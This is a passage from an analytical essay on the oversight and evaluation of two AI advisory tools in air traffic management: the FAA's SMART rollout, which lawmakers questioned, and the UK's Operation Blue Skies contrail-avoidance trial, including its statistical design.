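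The FAA's main reply is that people stay in charge. Its staff review every recommendation, local managers can turn one down, and SMART can't take control of an aircraft. Duffy has called SMART "dumb AI", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. The FAA's argument is stronger for SMART than for an agent that issues clearances, because flow managers usually have much longer to reject a plan. But it doesn't show how often SMART's forecasts are wrong, or whether busy managers would notice.

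Beyer later met the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported on 2 October that Beyer called it "a good conversation" that eased some of his worries. But a week later he helped lead a letter from more than two dozen lawmakers asking for a pause, and repeated his main demand that the FAA show through controllers' feedback and independently verified testing that the tool was safe.

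In their letter of 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), the lawmakers also asked why the FAA chose Washington, where a midair collision killed 67 people in January 2025. Many of their questions would make reasonable entry criteria for any advisory tool. They asked whether the FAA had formally approved SMART for service, completed its usual safety risk assessment, or skipped any review steps to meet the launch date. They also asked for results for severe weather, degraded data and outages, and how staff record the recommendations they override.

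They also asked whether SMART counts as high-impact AI under a White House budget office memorandum. That category includes AI in "traffic control systems". For high-impact AI, the memorandum requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and enough training for operators. The FAA could argue that a planning tool doesn't control traffic, but the lawmakers wanted its decision in writing.

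On 13 October, most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes their fear that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination is mainly a problem of language models, and it isn't clear whether SMART uses one. A wrong demand forecast seems more likely, and it could still overload a sector.

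The position of the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, is unclear. Neither Belmore nor Wilkinson quotes the union, and the October letter asks whether the FAA consulted it before the launch. Beyer's account of what controllers were told does not establish the union's position.

### Expansion before the evaluation ended

The October letter describes a 90-day evaluation that was to come before nationwide use. Counted from the launch, that period ends around 20 December. On 10 November, day 50, the FAA announced that it was expanding SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route control centres. Ryan (2026), in *Duffy*, reported that Duffy had promised "a slow roll into the airspace" in a mid-September speech, eight weeks before the expansion.

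The lawmakers had asked which data the evaluation would collect, who would run it, and what result would justify expansion. The FAA's November announcement didn't address their questions about testing and training, and no criteria for expansion appear to be public. The evaluation's results can still show whether SMART should stay in use, but they will come too late to determine whether to expand it. The first 50 days also fell outside the summer thunderstorm season and most of the winter weather.

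The FAA did publish one result, which Pope reports. The agency says SMART contributed to 180 reroutes, which saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel each. That is a total of 30 hours of flying time, from fewer than four flights a day. The saving per flight is larger than the 6 or 7 minutes that NASA's storm-routing tool achieved at American Airlines, but the FAA hasn't explained how it calculated the figure. It could include reroutes that would have happened anyway, as was the case with one of the NASA tool's shortcuts. It also leaves out any time that other flights lost, any recommendations that managers turned down, and any sectors that became overloaded.

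A gradual expansion would have given better evidence. The FAA could have put the 22 centres in random order and added two a week for 11 weeks. Each week it could have compared delays and overloads at centres with SMART and centres still waiting for it, in the same season and at similar traffic levels. Flights cross several centres, so SMART at one centre could have affected results at others, but the comparison would still have been far better evidence than an average over rerouted flights.

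Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because it doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The FAA's explanation is plausible, and the timing alone is not evidence against the tool.

Twenty-four House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had still received no substantive information proving that the FAA had properly validated SMART. They also raised reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace, asked what backup there is if SMART fails, and requested answers by 30 November. The FAA said it would respond directly to them, so it may have replied without publishing the answers.

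### Operation Blue Skies

Operation Blue Skies, a British trial of contrail avoidance, is moving into live operations more cautiously. Contrails are thin clouds that form behind aircraft in cold, humid air, and some persist and trap heat. Google's AI models forecast where warming contrails are likely to form, and controllers at NATS move selected flights to a different level. The trial covers Shanwick, the eastern half of the North Atlantic corridor. As with SMART, controllers remain responsible for separation.

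The £5 million programme will have 20 to 40 test days in each of two winters, 2026–27 and 2027–28, at times of lower traffic, according to the Aerospace Technology Institute (ATI), which helps manage the public funding. NATS is responsible for a safety assessment and for training the controllers. Imperial College London and the University of Cambridge will evaluate the results, rather than the company that makes the forecasts. Each test day ends with a return to normal operations, and the team will have time between the winters to change the method. ATI's announcement doesn't include any stopping rules, though NATS may set some in its safety assessment. No results appear to be public yet.

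International Airport Review reports that the level changes will typically be about 2,000 feet. Around 10,000 flights a year should pass through the airspace during trial hours, or 250 to 500 per test day, and only a small percentage will need to change level.

Researchers could test the forecasts without a live trial by leaving every flight on its planned level and using satellite images to check whether contrails form where the model predicts. But they couldn't see how often a controller would refuse a change because another aircraft was already at the new level, or how changes would affect other flights. If one aircraft moves down from flight level 360 to 340, another that wanted 340 may have to fly at 320 and burn more fuel. In the live trial, researchers can count such cases and measure how long a change takes to arrange, which matters because NATS controls the traffic while AirNav Ireland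 handles the voice radio.

To measure the climate benefit, the team still has to estimate what contrails would have formed without the changes. It could identify suitable days from the forecast and choose at random which ones to use for the trial. If it simply picked the days with the worst forecasts, the remaining days would be a poor comparison. With $n$ test days and as many comparison days, the smallest reduction it would have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

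$$\Delta \approx 2.8\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $s$ is the day-to-day variation in contrail warming, as a fraction of the average. If $s$ were 0.8, 40 test days over the two winters could reveal a reduction of about 50%, and 80 days a reduction of about 35%. The team could detect smaller effects by adjusting for the weather. Comparing flights within a single day would provide more data, but it would miss the effects that moved flights have on others.

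The trial will provide much less evidence about rare dangers. If one flight in 20 changes level, controllers will make about 1,000 changes over both winters. A problem that affects one change in 50 should turn up about 20 times. But even if none of the 1,000 changes caused a loss of separation, the rule of three would show only that the rate was probably below one in 333. Success in quiet hours also would not show that the method works at peak times, when the level a flight needs is more likely to be occupied.
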